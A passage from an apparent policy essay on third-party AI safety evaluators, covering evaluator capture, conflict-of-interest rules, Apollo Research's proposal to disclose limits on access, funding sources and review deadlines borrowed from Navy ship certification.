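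Capture is harder to prevent, because AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Yet according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than an inspector, though its work may be useful.

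Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to say publicly what it could not examine as an essential protection. Readers can then discount a favourable report based on poor access. This works well against misleading reassurance, but it does not stop a company that accepts bad publicity and proceeds. Funding from a government or an industry-wide levy would further reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate, though they would then depend on whoever distributes the money.

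It is partly fair to blame reviewers for delay. A reviewer who is held responsible only for missed hazards has little reason to approve quickly, and developers will resent waiting for someone whom the delay doesn't hurt. The Navy's approach of writing achievable requirements before construction begins helps, because builders don't learn about a new requirement on the day they want to sail. An AI developer could likewise agree on tests and thresholds with a reviewer before training, and pay for enough staff to finish the review on time. The reviewer could have a deadline for each decision but no quota for approvals. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the gate should stay closed, and the company should publish how often this happens.
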